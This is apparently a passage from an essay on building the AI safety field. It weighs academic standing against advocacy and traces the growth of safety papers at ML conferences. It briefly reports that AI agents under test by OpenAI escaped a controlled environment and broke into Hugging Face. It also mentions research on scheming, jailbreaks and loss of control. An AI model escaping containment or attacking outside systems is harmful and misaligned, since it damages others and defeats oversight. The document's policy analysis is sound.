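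The International AI Safety Report had a similar history on a larger scale. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in late 2023, and Bengio's team published it for the Paris summit in early 2025. Bengio led 96 experts. An advisory panel included nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The work took many months and needed dedicated administrative staff. The team also used sources that weren't peer-reviewed, and judged sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they described their methods and limitations.

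The International AI Safety Report was meant to summarise evidence and disagreement, not to recommend laws. Experts were divided over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the report found partial evidence for all three. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early on thin evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, while waiting may leave them unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

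Both California documents used this work. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's abilities and risks on it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated its three categories of risk and quoted the evidence dilemma. A state legislature was therefore using Bengio's summary less than two years after it was commissioned.

However, four of those who worked on the California report (Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Deborah Raji and Dawn Song) are also listed as authors on the international one. This probably helped the evidence spread quickly. It also means agreement between the two documents is weaker confirmation than if separate groups had reached the same view.

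Governments were free to ignore the international report, and some did. Although 96 experts had written it for the Paris summit, their combined standing did not set the agenda there. US vice president J. D. Vance told delegates that he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity."

Bengio's career suggests that the field can gain influence faster by winning over established researchers than by training professors. He had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for decades of work on neural networks when he changed his mind and made safety his main concern.

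### Does policy need scientific consensus first?

Bommasani thinks that summaries of evidence are not enough. He separates producing evidence from summarising it and from forming a consensus about what it shows. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but when he wrote, he knew of no established process for forming a consensus. A new United Nations scientific panel on AI might have filled the gap, but he thought its role was unclear and possibly in jeopardy because of President Trump's remarks at the UN.

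He wants NeurIPS to do it. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it could involve a large share of the world's AI scientists, and policymakers would have reason to trust the result. He proposes inexpensive trials:

- a standing group that works on consensus all year and reports at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or resolve conflicting evidence
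- public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after them

The topics would be technical questions that laws already depend on. The European Union, for example, requires some developers to test their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but experts haven't agreed on which methods those are. Scientists would help regulators by agreeing on which tests are trustworthy and how much they cost, and they could do so without taking a position on whether AI should be regulated at all.

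Bommasani expects many AI researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that researchers disagree too much to reach any consensus. He replies that NeurIPS already publishes policy research, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely until they had spent years working toward consensus. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on better ways to measure it.

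The climate example also shows the plan's weaknesses. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years. Its scientists reach agreement through discussion, without voting, and governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, though scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. Bommasani reports critics' claim that seeking agreement leads the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus process for AI could therefore be firmest on the questions that matter least to someone worried about losing control of AI.

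Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a more fundamental challenge in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence but warn that governments which demand too much of it before acting will neglect some risks and help companies delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. To show how familiar this argument sounds, Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

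They give several reasons why existing evidence is a poor guide. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and companies choose what to disclose. Past evidence can also mislead when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues also worry about who produces the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and according to one study, most computer science professors have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. The concern is greater if companies also write much of the most-cited safety research. One of their examples is a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that rules committing governments heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues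 say that five of the 17 had company ties the article did not disclose. The five included Li and Liang, who both later appeared on the title page of the California report under their Stanford affiliations alone. A version of the article published in 2025 did list several of the ties, including theirs.

The California report gives little sign of capture. Industry groups opposed SB 53 even though it was narrower than the advice behind it. The two sides also agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, as Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules shows. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, limit what a company may do. Process rules govern how it works, for example by requiring it to register a model, document its tests or report accidents. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a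 reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence at a low cost.

They list 15 process rules that governments could adopt. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. The list includes whistleblower protections, incident reports and published safety plans, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommended and SB 53 requires. Tran and colleagues add some support for the suspicion of industry by pointing out that companies call for evidence-based policy but supply less evidence than universities or civil society groups when an agency asks for it. They suggest that the call may be a delaying tactic.

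The disagreement is mainly about rules that restrict what companies build, and short timelines make it more pressing. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut their systems down. After a year of expert work, California instead passed a law about disclosure. That may still have been a good trade, since the alternative in 2024 was no law. But if an automated AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, a government that waits for strong evidence before imposing such rules could act too late for them to work. An academic field whose influence depends on careful evidence is poorly placed to argue for acting before that evidence exists.

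### Would standing built now arrive in time?

Building academic standing is among the slow projects most exposed to short timelines. Suppose someone starts a doctorate in 2027 and needs fifteen years before governments ask her to lead a panel. She gets there in 2042, four years after Ord's median date, so S is below one half even on his broad forecast, and below 0.24 on the forecast Kokotajlo held in early 2026.

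The residual value, r, is hard to estimate. Officials who can ask an AI for technical advice will need a professor's knowledge less. They may still want someone independent to tell them whether to rely on a safety argument written by a company's own AI, and a long public record would help with that. With r at 0.2 and S at 0.45, the fifteen-year path keeps 56% of its value. With S at 0.1, a guess for the shortest forecasts, it keeps 28%.

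The calculation is very different for people further along in their careers. For an associate professor who needs five more years, S is 0.8 on Ord's forecast, and someone who already has the standing loses nothing to delay. Short timelines therefore favour established academics and efforts to persuade more of them to work on AI safety.

Junior researchers can also gain influence through the standing of senior colleagues. Bommasani was early in his career when he became one of the two lead writers of the California report, which drew its authority from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar. A doctoral student who drafts for a senior panel can affect a law within a year. But she needs senior people who will hire her, so a few professors determine how much influence many younger researchers have.

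The number of seats on expert panels also limits how much influence extra professors would add. The California report names 23 contributors, and the international report involved about a hundred people, some of whom worked on both. A new safety professor at Stanford or Berkeley would compete with colleagues whom panels already invite. A new professor in a country with no safety expert might be her government's only qualified nominee, and panels that balance their members by region would have a reason to choose her. Funders who want academic standing to influence policy within a few years would probably do better to support scientists in such countries who are already well known there.

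Timing also matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet, early design choices shape later ones and become hard to undo as people build on them. New York's RAISE Act already uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. If other governments copy them too, the experts whom officials consult in the next year or two will have more influence on the rules than scholars who become eminent in the 2040s.

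## Would advocacy achieve more than academic credibility in the time available?

An established scholar influences policy only if officials hear from her. Some professional AI lobbyists think the field already produces more research than anyone delivers to officials, and conclude that people who expect transformative AI soon should talk to officials instead of writing more papers.

### Counting researchers and advocates

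In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, made this case in a series of forum posts. To measure the imbalance between research and advocacy, he used AI governance organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn to sort their US policy staff by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, counted communications directors and government relations staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. That gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

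He left out government employees, most professors, everyone in technical alignment, and organisations that mainly recruit people, raise money or run conferences. Different choices would have changed the ratio, but not enough to remove the imbalance.

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None (his own figure) | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff, all as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, all as researchers | 4.0 |
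| Add 64 researchers at three British groups whose work also bears on US policy | 4.8 |
| Assume each researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a full-time advocate | 2.8 |

He excluded his own staff because most of the field's large funders had refused to support his group and he expected all of his staff to lose their jobs. So he had a personal reason to think that funders undervalue advocacy. He also kept the list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted people. The weakest part of the method is its reliance on job titles, since a policy analyst who spends half her week with congressional staff counts as a researcher. But about 73 of the 202.5 researchers would have to be doing the work of advocates for the two groups to be equal in size, so the imbalance was probably real.

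He calls it a mistake because research helps only by making advocates more effective. He thinks a large movement can use some researchers, but in a very small one everyone should be advocating. Most governance papers help even less, because they comment on policies that nobody has drafted.

The analogy is too strict, because officials also find research without an advocate's help, and one paper can serve any number of readers. But the second point also helps his case, because if papers last, advocates can use existing ones for some time, and writing more is less urgent.

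He listed eleven "orphaned" proposals that researchers had described but that nobody, to his knowledge, had turned into text a legislator or company could adopt. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share most of the profits from transformative AI, but nobody had drafted the clause for a company's charter. In 2021 the legal research group LawAI proposed that the government promise not to prosecute companies under competition law for meeting to agree on safety standards, but nobody had written the letter for an official to sign.

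Much of the missing work is drafting, which the director thinks researchers could learn from a $50 textbook. So the proposals nobody took up are better evidence that researchers stop too early than that the field has too many researchers.

### Is political will the shortage?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2026) extends the argument beyond Washington. Charbel-Raphaël, who criticised Nesov's argument in favour of unfinished theory, runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. He argues that companies and governments already know of many useful safety measures but don't apply them because the people in charge don't believe the danger is real. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% if the world tries as little as it does now, and 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown.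 Greenblatt had earlier put the second figure at 7%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

He wants to reach the 100 or so people who set the direction of AI policy worldwide, plus about 1,000 around them, such as advisers, staffers and leading journalists. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He bases this on two years of his own meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies, not on a survey. He tells readers to discount his view because his organisation does the work he recommends.

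Some of his other numbers need correcting. His ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate comes from the 2025 count, which was about a year old by then and covered only the United States. He also says that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide do advocacy, but he appears to have taken that share from the same American ratio.

His most striking figure comes from the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. Of these, 518 contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". CeSIA had searched for exact strings, so its counts missed submissions that warned about losing control of AI in other words. A commenter had an AI model read every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar.

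Charbel-Raphaël accepted that his search for "takeover" was too narrow. He used an AI model to check 64 submissions that his tool had tagged, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. He may have missed a few, since the commenter's search had turned up more than 64. After this correction, about one submission in fourteen raised loss of control, and probably fewer than one in a hundred raised extinction. Those shares are still low, but they are weak evidence of what the officials he wants to reach believe, because most of the submissions came from other people.

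The evidence on the US Congress is better. By mid-2026 about 40 members, or 7%, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control of AI, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by autumn 2027. But public discussion takes little commitment, and Charbel-Raphaël counts only about three members who make some personal sacrifice to push for safety.

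The main obstacle to reaching the rest is probably getting busy people to agree to meet, rather than a shortage of advocates. If the 56 American advocates had to meet all thousand targets four times a year, each would have 72 meetings a year, fewer than two a week. That seems manageable, even though advocates have other work and can't easily meet officials in Paris or Delhi. Academic standing might help them get meetings, although the record in Brussels is discouraging. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

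Charbel-Raphaël also thinks advocacy will keep its value longer than research, because AI can speed up research but won't by default speed up agreement between people. If he is right, r is higher for the relationships an advocate builds than for most papers, at least while officials still make the decisions.

### What advocates get from research

One commenter on the 2025 posts pointed to the success of *AI 2027*. The vice president had read it, and most of the work behind it was research. The commenter added that Yoshua Bengio does more for AI safety than a large number of full-time advocates could, and that good research might persuade the next Bengio.

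The director agreed about Bengio but expected diminishing returns from recruiting more famous computer scientists. He wrote that the first to support a policy can transform the debate, while the tenth mostly adds to a survey count. In his view, anyone hoping to recruit the next one should pick a few candidates, find out what they are unsure about and do the research that would answer their questions. He classed *AI 2027* as advocacy because it tells a story that pushes readers towards government oversight and leaves the supporting research on secondary pages.

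Another commenter warned against overrating the scenario, since a vice president can read something without changing what the government does. This commenter wanted its lead author, Kokotajlo, to spend more time meeting officials, and said a general lobbyist couldn't take his place because people without deep knowledge of AI give poor answers to congressional staff, who ask why programmers can't simply write in the goals they want or why existing laws aren't enough. *AI 2027* is therefore a better argument for sending researchers to meet officials than for replacing them with lobbyists.

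Another objection is that a crisis will persuade officials, whatever advocates do. Charbel-Raphaël replies that a disaster changes minds only if people already know what it would mean and what to do about it. Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had worried the officials he met about hacking, but most did not think beyond that risk, and some asked whether it was just hype.

### Whom officials heard from in autumn 2026

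A better test came within weeks of his essay. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Sanders then invited three speakers, none from the leading AI companies, to a private briefing for senators on 16 September. A week later the UN Security Council heard from four people, and The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives their speaking order.

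| Speaker | Audience | Source of standing |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | US senators | Nobel Prize in Physics; left Google in 2023 and warned about AI |
| Max Tegmark | US senators | MIT physicist; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk |
| Ajeya Cotra | US senators | Helped investigate the Hugging Face attack |
| Yoshua Bengio | Security Council | Leading computer scientist; co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI |
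| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | Security Council | Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Clément Delangue | Security Council | Co-founder of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked |

Hinton and Bengio had earned their standing over decades of research that had little to do with safety. Cotra's standing came from knowing exactly what had happened, and she could investigate it because she had already spent years on AI risk. If the field had trained nobody before 2026, it would have had no one like her to send.

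Academics had a smaller share of the Security Council's time in 2026 than in 2025. The two outside experts who briefed the Council in September 2025 were both computer scientists, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In 2026 Bengio shared the session with three executives. He spoke first, as co-chair of a panel that the General Assembly had created the year before, so the panel gave a scientist a formal place in the discussion sooner than Bommasani had feared.

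Advocates worked less visibly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that advocacy groups and AI companies were both commenting on an unpublished Senate bill. On the day of Hinton's briefing, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which Tegmark's institute also signed. The coalition based its case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, without appealing to academic research. Gold also reports that a resigning Anthropic researcher, whose standing came from his work at a leading company, had "jolted" some lawmakers with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

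The briefings support Charbel-Raphaël's view that relationships have to exist before a crisis. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, Sanders knew whom to call because he had already met with AI researchers. He had held a public discussion with Hinton. In April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), he had also brought Tegmark together with researchers from Canada and China to discuss existential risk.

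Speaker lists show who had access, which is different from influence. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at the Security Council, Britain, France and China all wanted more public control of AI, while the United States opposed a global regulator. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. More advocates or more professors would not necessarily have changed that.

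Access can also help the other side. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes nine private forums that the Senate's Democratic leader held in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, and the resulting report emphasised funding for AI and had little on safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg, who both campaign for public hearings, blame the secrecy for part of this failure.

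### Does advocacy use up credibility?

The September briefings depended on scientific credibility that advocates had not created and could not have created in time. But that credibility had little effect on policy until somebody invited the scientists and drafted something for lawmakers to vote on, so advocacy and credibility are complements. Because the supply of famous scientists is nearly fixed for the next two or three years, extra effort in that time should go mostly to using their credibility through meetings, briefings and drafting.

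Advocacy also takes time. Charbel-Raphaël cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known ways of changing minds, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. A researcher who moves into advocacy in early 2027 and needs a year to learn the work and meet the right staff would be useful in 2028, which is soon enough on Ord's forecast but perhaps too late on the AI Futures Project's.

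Warnings can also damage the reputation that makes people listen to them. NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton told lawmakers they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. If late 2027 passes without an obvious disaster, opponents will quote him, just as they quote forecasters who named a year. Advocacy groups may also be left out of technical discussions. Charbel-Raphaël says that international institutions invite CeSIA into theirs partly because they don't see it as a campaign group.

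Bengio has had to balance advocacy against credibility. In October 2025 the campaigner Connor Leahy criticised an update to his International AI Safety Report for leaving out superintelligence and loss of control. Such restraint may help governments trust him to assess evidence for them. He drew on some of that trust to argue for action at the Security Council, where he called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

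How much credibility scientists should use on advocacy now depends on when they expect transformative AI. Under the forecast Kokotajlo held in early 2026, a scientist who saved her reputation until 2033 would probably be too late to use it, so she would waste more of it by holding back than by speaking out. Someone who shares Ord's forecast should worry more about the 2030s, when officials will need scientists they still trust. Advocacy also doesn't train successors to scientists like Hinton, who is in his late seventies. A sensible division would keep the people who assess evidence for governments out of campaigns and let others speak as bluntly as they like.

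Charbel-Raphaël wants at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. By the 2025 count, equal numbers would mean moving about 73 American researchers into advocacy, leaving 129 to draft policies and answer officials' questions. Three advocates for every researcher would leave about 65 researchers. That might be enough to serve officials well until 2028, but the field would have few people to choose from when it needed experts in 2035.

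## Has safety research become part of mainstream machine learning?

Advocacy to change what officials do is one slow strategy. Another is to get machine-learning researchers to treat safety as a normal subject in their field, where most people who build AI systems train.

What a discipline studies depends heavily on which papers its conferences accept. A doctoral student in machine learning needs papers at conferences such as NeurIPS to get a good job, and volunteer reviewers decide which papers get in. If the reviewers have never heard of her topic, or doubt that it is science, she will probably choose another one. A field-builder can persuade a conference to open a safety track, which brings in reviewers who know the subject. Grants let a professor hire students to work on safety, and courses teach those students the open problems. Some of the students later become professors who review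 papers, teach and apply for grants, which makes it easier for the next students to enter the field. A track can open in about a year, but a student who starts a doctorate now is unlikely to be a professor before the mid-2030s.

Mentors and institutions can discourage some kinds of safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants. Researchers from every discipline agreed that the field needs more of it, but technical researchers tended to value it less. Many reported tensions with their mentors and institutions, and shortages of time, money and participants.

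Supporters of bringing safety research into mainstream machine learning think it matters even if transformative AI arrives soon. A company's safety team can't examine every decision its engineers make, so a lot depends on what ordinary researchers notice, and most of them come from mainstream machine learning. The evidence for this link between the field and companies is thin. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says that academic experts constantly move into company labs and back, but it doesn't measure what they bring with them. Timing is also a problem for part of the strategy, because a student who takes a safety course in 2027 may not join a company until 2030, whereas a conference paper can reach current employees within months.

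### What the conferences publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) measured how much safety research ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers and sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic. The study defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

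In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers, or 0.5% of the total. The number reached 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when safety papers overtook ethics papers. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences.

The mix of topics changed as well. The paper counts in this table follow from Silva's percentages.

| Kind of safety research | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
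|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, alignment training and evaluation | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Supervising advanced AI, and governance | about 9% (3) | about 7% (about 90) |

The percentages for 2020 are unstable because a single paper accounted for three percentage points that year. Theorists working on agent foundations kept publishing a handful of papers a year, but their share fell sharply because the rest of the field grew.

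A second language model agreed with the first on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, after weighting to match the full set. The two agreed less on whether safety was a real goal of a paper, which is the weakest part of the method, but such errors are far too small to explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

Safety has become a mainstream research subject, accounting for about one paper in sixteen. Supporters also want researchers to consider safety routinely in their other work. These figures count only papers that are mainly about safety, so they don't measure how often the researchers who write the rest check, for example, a new training method for dangerous side effects.

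### An older kind of safety research

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found a longer tradition of safety research than a count starting at 34 papers would suggest. It reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. Much of this work applies ordinary engineering concerns to AI. Some researchers borrow from control theory to keep a robot within safe limits while it learns. Others borrow from reliability engineering so that a classifier still works when its data are noisy, or from cybersecurity so that an attacker can't fool it with a doctored image.

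The largest group of papers dealt with noise and unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code, which are the worries closest to an AI takeover. Part of this pattern comes from the search, which used variants of "robust" alongside "safe" and "align" and left out forums such as LessWrong.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't dismiss extreme risks, but they see three drawbacks in defining the field by them. Researchers who came to safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field cares only about extinction, and people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may resist safety measures in general. All three would make it harder to build the field quickly. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years keeping medical software accurate on blurry scans could start working on language models next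 month if she feels welcome in the field.

The older tradition also makes the growth figures harder to interpret. Silva counted attacks on language models as safety research but attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research, so a researcher who switched from fooling image classifiers to writing jailbreaks for chatbots raised the safety count while doing much the same work.

A broader definition of safety gives a very different result. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also sorted conference papers from these years, but they counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva compared the two sets and classed only 27% of their safety papers as safety and another 31% as reliability. Some of the growth since 2020 is therefore a change of label, although nobody has worked out how much.

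### Companies write the papers that others cite

Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six leading American universities. The universities published about twice as many as the companies, 795 against 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities did. This supports the concern of Casper and colleagues that companies write much of the most influential safety research.

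Citations are an imperfect measure. People cite a company's paper partly because they use its model, and universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine. But the data leave out the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, so OpenAI's real lead is larger. Safety also made up a slightly larger share of the companies' generative-AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

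The theory behind mainstream field-building is that good habits spread from universities into companies. The citations suggest that a lot of influence runs the other way, with company researchers choosing the problems and academics following. Company research mostly covered training and testing a model before release. Strauss and colleagues found only 67 company papers, after adjusting for shared authorship, on topics such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion and false answers.

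Companies also hold some results back. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that the company's policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, which affected the projects people were willing to start. Academics who rely on the companies' publications may therefore see a selective account of their research.

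### Why many safety researchers skip the conferences

The people most worried about catastrophe often publish outside mainstream machine learning venues. Transformer describes a parallel system in which young researchers get training, funding and an audience without leaving the AI safety community. Many post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, where they get detailed comments within days.

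Short timelines are one reason some safety researchers don't publish papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Researchers gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, other reasons. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write one.

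Peer review in machine learning is flawed, since the work is unpaid and some tired reviewers hand it to ChatGPT, but skipping it also causes problems. Researchers in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where others published them. A group of critics compared research on scheming AI with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers who badly wanted to see a result read too much into their evidence. The critics want stricter standards because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

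Transformer based its account on interviews, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the community Transformer criticises. This gives Transformer good access and some reason to soften its criticism, so the criticism it does make is probably sincere.

Roytburg and Miller measured a related kind of isolation, between safety and ethics. In a network of 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in their set, they found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same camp. That share rose to 89.7% when they removed the 200 best-connected authors, so the links between the camps depended on few people. The divide is less sharp than these figures suggest, since about half of the researchers in the network had used vocabulary from both fields in their papers. The reliance on so few people is encouraging for a funder who needs results quickly, because supporting a few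 dozen of them costs little and doesn't require training new PhDs.

### Field-building or commercial demand?

The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, and it rose 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024 alone. New graduates can't have written most of the papers added that year, so established researchers must have changed subject. They had a strong reason to, because millions of people were using chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies needed models that would follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Silva also links the shift in topics to the spread of chat models. Field-builders may have contributed to the longer-term rise, since they had spent years paying for students, courses and workshops, and a doctoral student they recruited in 2019 would have been publishing by 2024.

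The topics support the same conclusion. There were roughly 1,250 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and about 60% of the increase concerns attacking, defending, training or evaluating models. Companies would have wanted most of that work even if nobody had worried about extinction. By 2025 their customers were asking for it too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025.

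AI ethics had committed researchers and its own conferences throughout these years, but its share of papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Strauss and colleagues found that only academics still paid attention to research on ethics and bias. If building a community were enough for a field to grow, ethics should have grown faster. The comparison with safety is imperfect, because safety also had richer donors. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI.

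The growth of interpretability, which accounts for about a third of the total growth, can more plausibly be credited to field-building because interpretability has fewer immediate commercial uses. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study interpretability, wrote in 2024 that some professors of language processing took up the subject because eager trainees needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and thinks the enthusiasm for interpretability is misguided, attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, so the pressure on professors to take up the subject has probably increased.

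The two causes also worked together, since a small community had worked out some of the methods before there was a market for them. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment and evaluation research back to people who worried about existential risk, and say that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. Without that community, companies would probably still have developed defences against jailbreaks, somewhat later and under a different name, but interpretability would probably be a much smaller subject.

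For someone who expects transformative AI soon, how fast the change happened matters more than who deserves the credit. A large discipline took up a new subject in about two years because people who already had the skills found it worthwhile. Grants to established professors, access to good models and a list of well-defined problems can all produce that effect quickly, in less than five years.

### Did the right research spread?

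*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by how much they would reduce severe harm and how much $10 million could achieve in two years. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Tests for deception and scheming scored highly, as did oversight of AI agents. The survey had only 53 respondents, and each of these areas received only three to nine ratings.

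The conferences publish very little of this research. In six years of papers, Silva found 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on AI control and one on biological risk, which together make up 1.3% of safety papers. The true figure must be higher, because the study left out workshops, preprints and the conferences' benchmark tracks, where researchers publish many new tests. Even so, Silva found 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) under the same rules.

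Interpretability is the largest topic, with 761 papers, but its value depends more on when transformative AI arrives. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues thought that a deep understanding of how models work was very important, but that $10 million and two years would not achieve much. They expected it to need larger programmes over several years. Work on that timescale suits universities and fits a forecast like Ord's. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 would rather have had 14 papers on interpretability and 761 on the topic that had 14.

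Silva's own complaint, by contrast, is that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out the people whom existing systems already hurt. The study tested whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community in its abstract. Only about 11% mentioned harm to any people or social group, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Mainstream machine learning rewards work that a computer can score, which frustrates both people who fear an AI takeover and people who study discrimination, though the two groups rarely want the same research. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while around 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Reviewers can judge a higher benchmark score in minutes, but they can't judge the conceptual arguments that Carlsmith worries about as quickly.

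This also lowers the lasting value of the safety research that has spread. Given the results Chen and colleagues got from AI agents, another hundred students who can raise a jailbreak score would probably add little once companies use such agents widely. Field-builders who want mainstream safety research to keep its value should press conferences to accept more work that no benchmark covers, including studies of how AI affects people, and find reviewers who can assess it.

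## Do norms formed among researchers change what AI companies do?

Wider acceptance of safety research can change which papers conferences publish, but companies decide which models to train and when to release them. That acceptance will matter soon only if researchers' ideas of good practice affect those decisions.

A research norm is a shared expectation about how people in a field should work, which they enforce by approving, criticising or refusing to cooperate. Machine-learning researchers, for example, expect one another to keep test data out of the training data, although no law requires it. A norm can influence a company in several ways:

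- Employees who hold it may object, refuse a task or leave, which hurts a company that competes for a small number of skilled people.
- A company that openly breaks it may lose the trust of customers, recruits and officials.
- A good technical argument can persuade managers that breaking the norm would harm the company itself.
- Legislators may later turn it into a rule, which also binds companies that ignored it.

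### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but that the conference did not reject papers on that basis alone.

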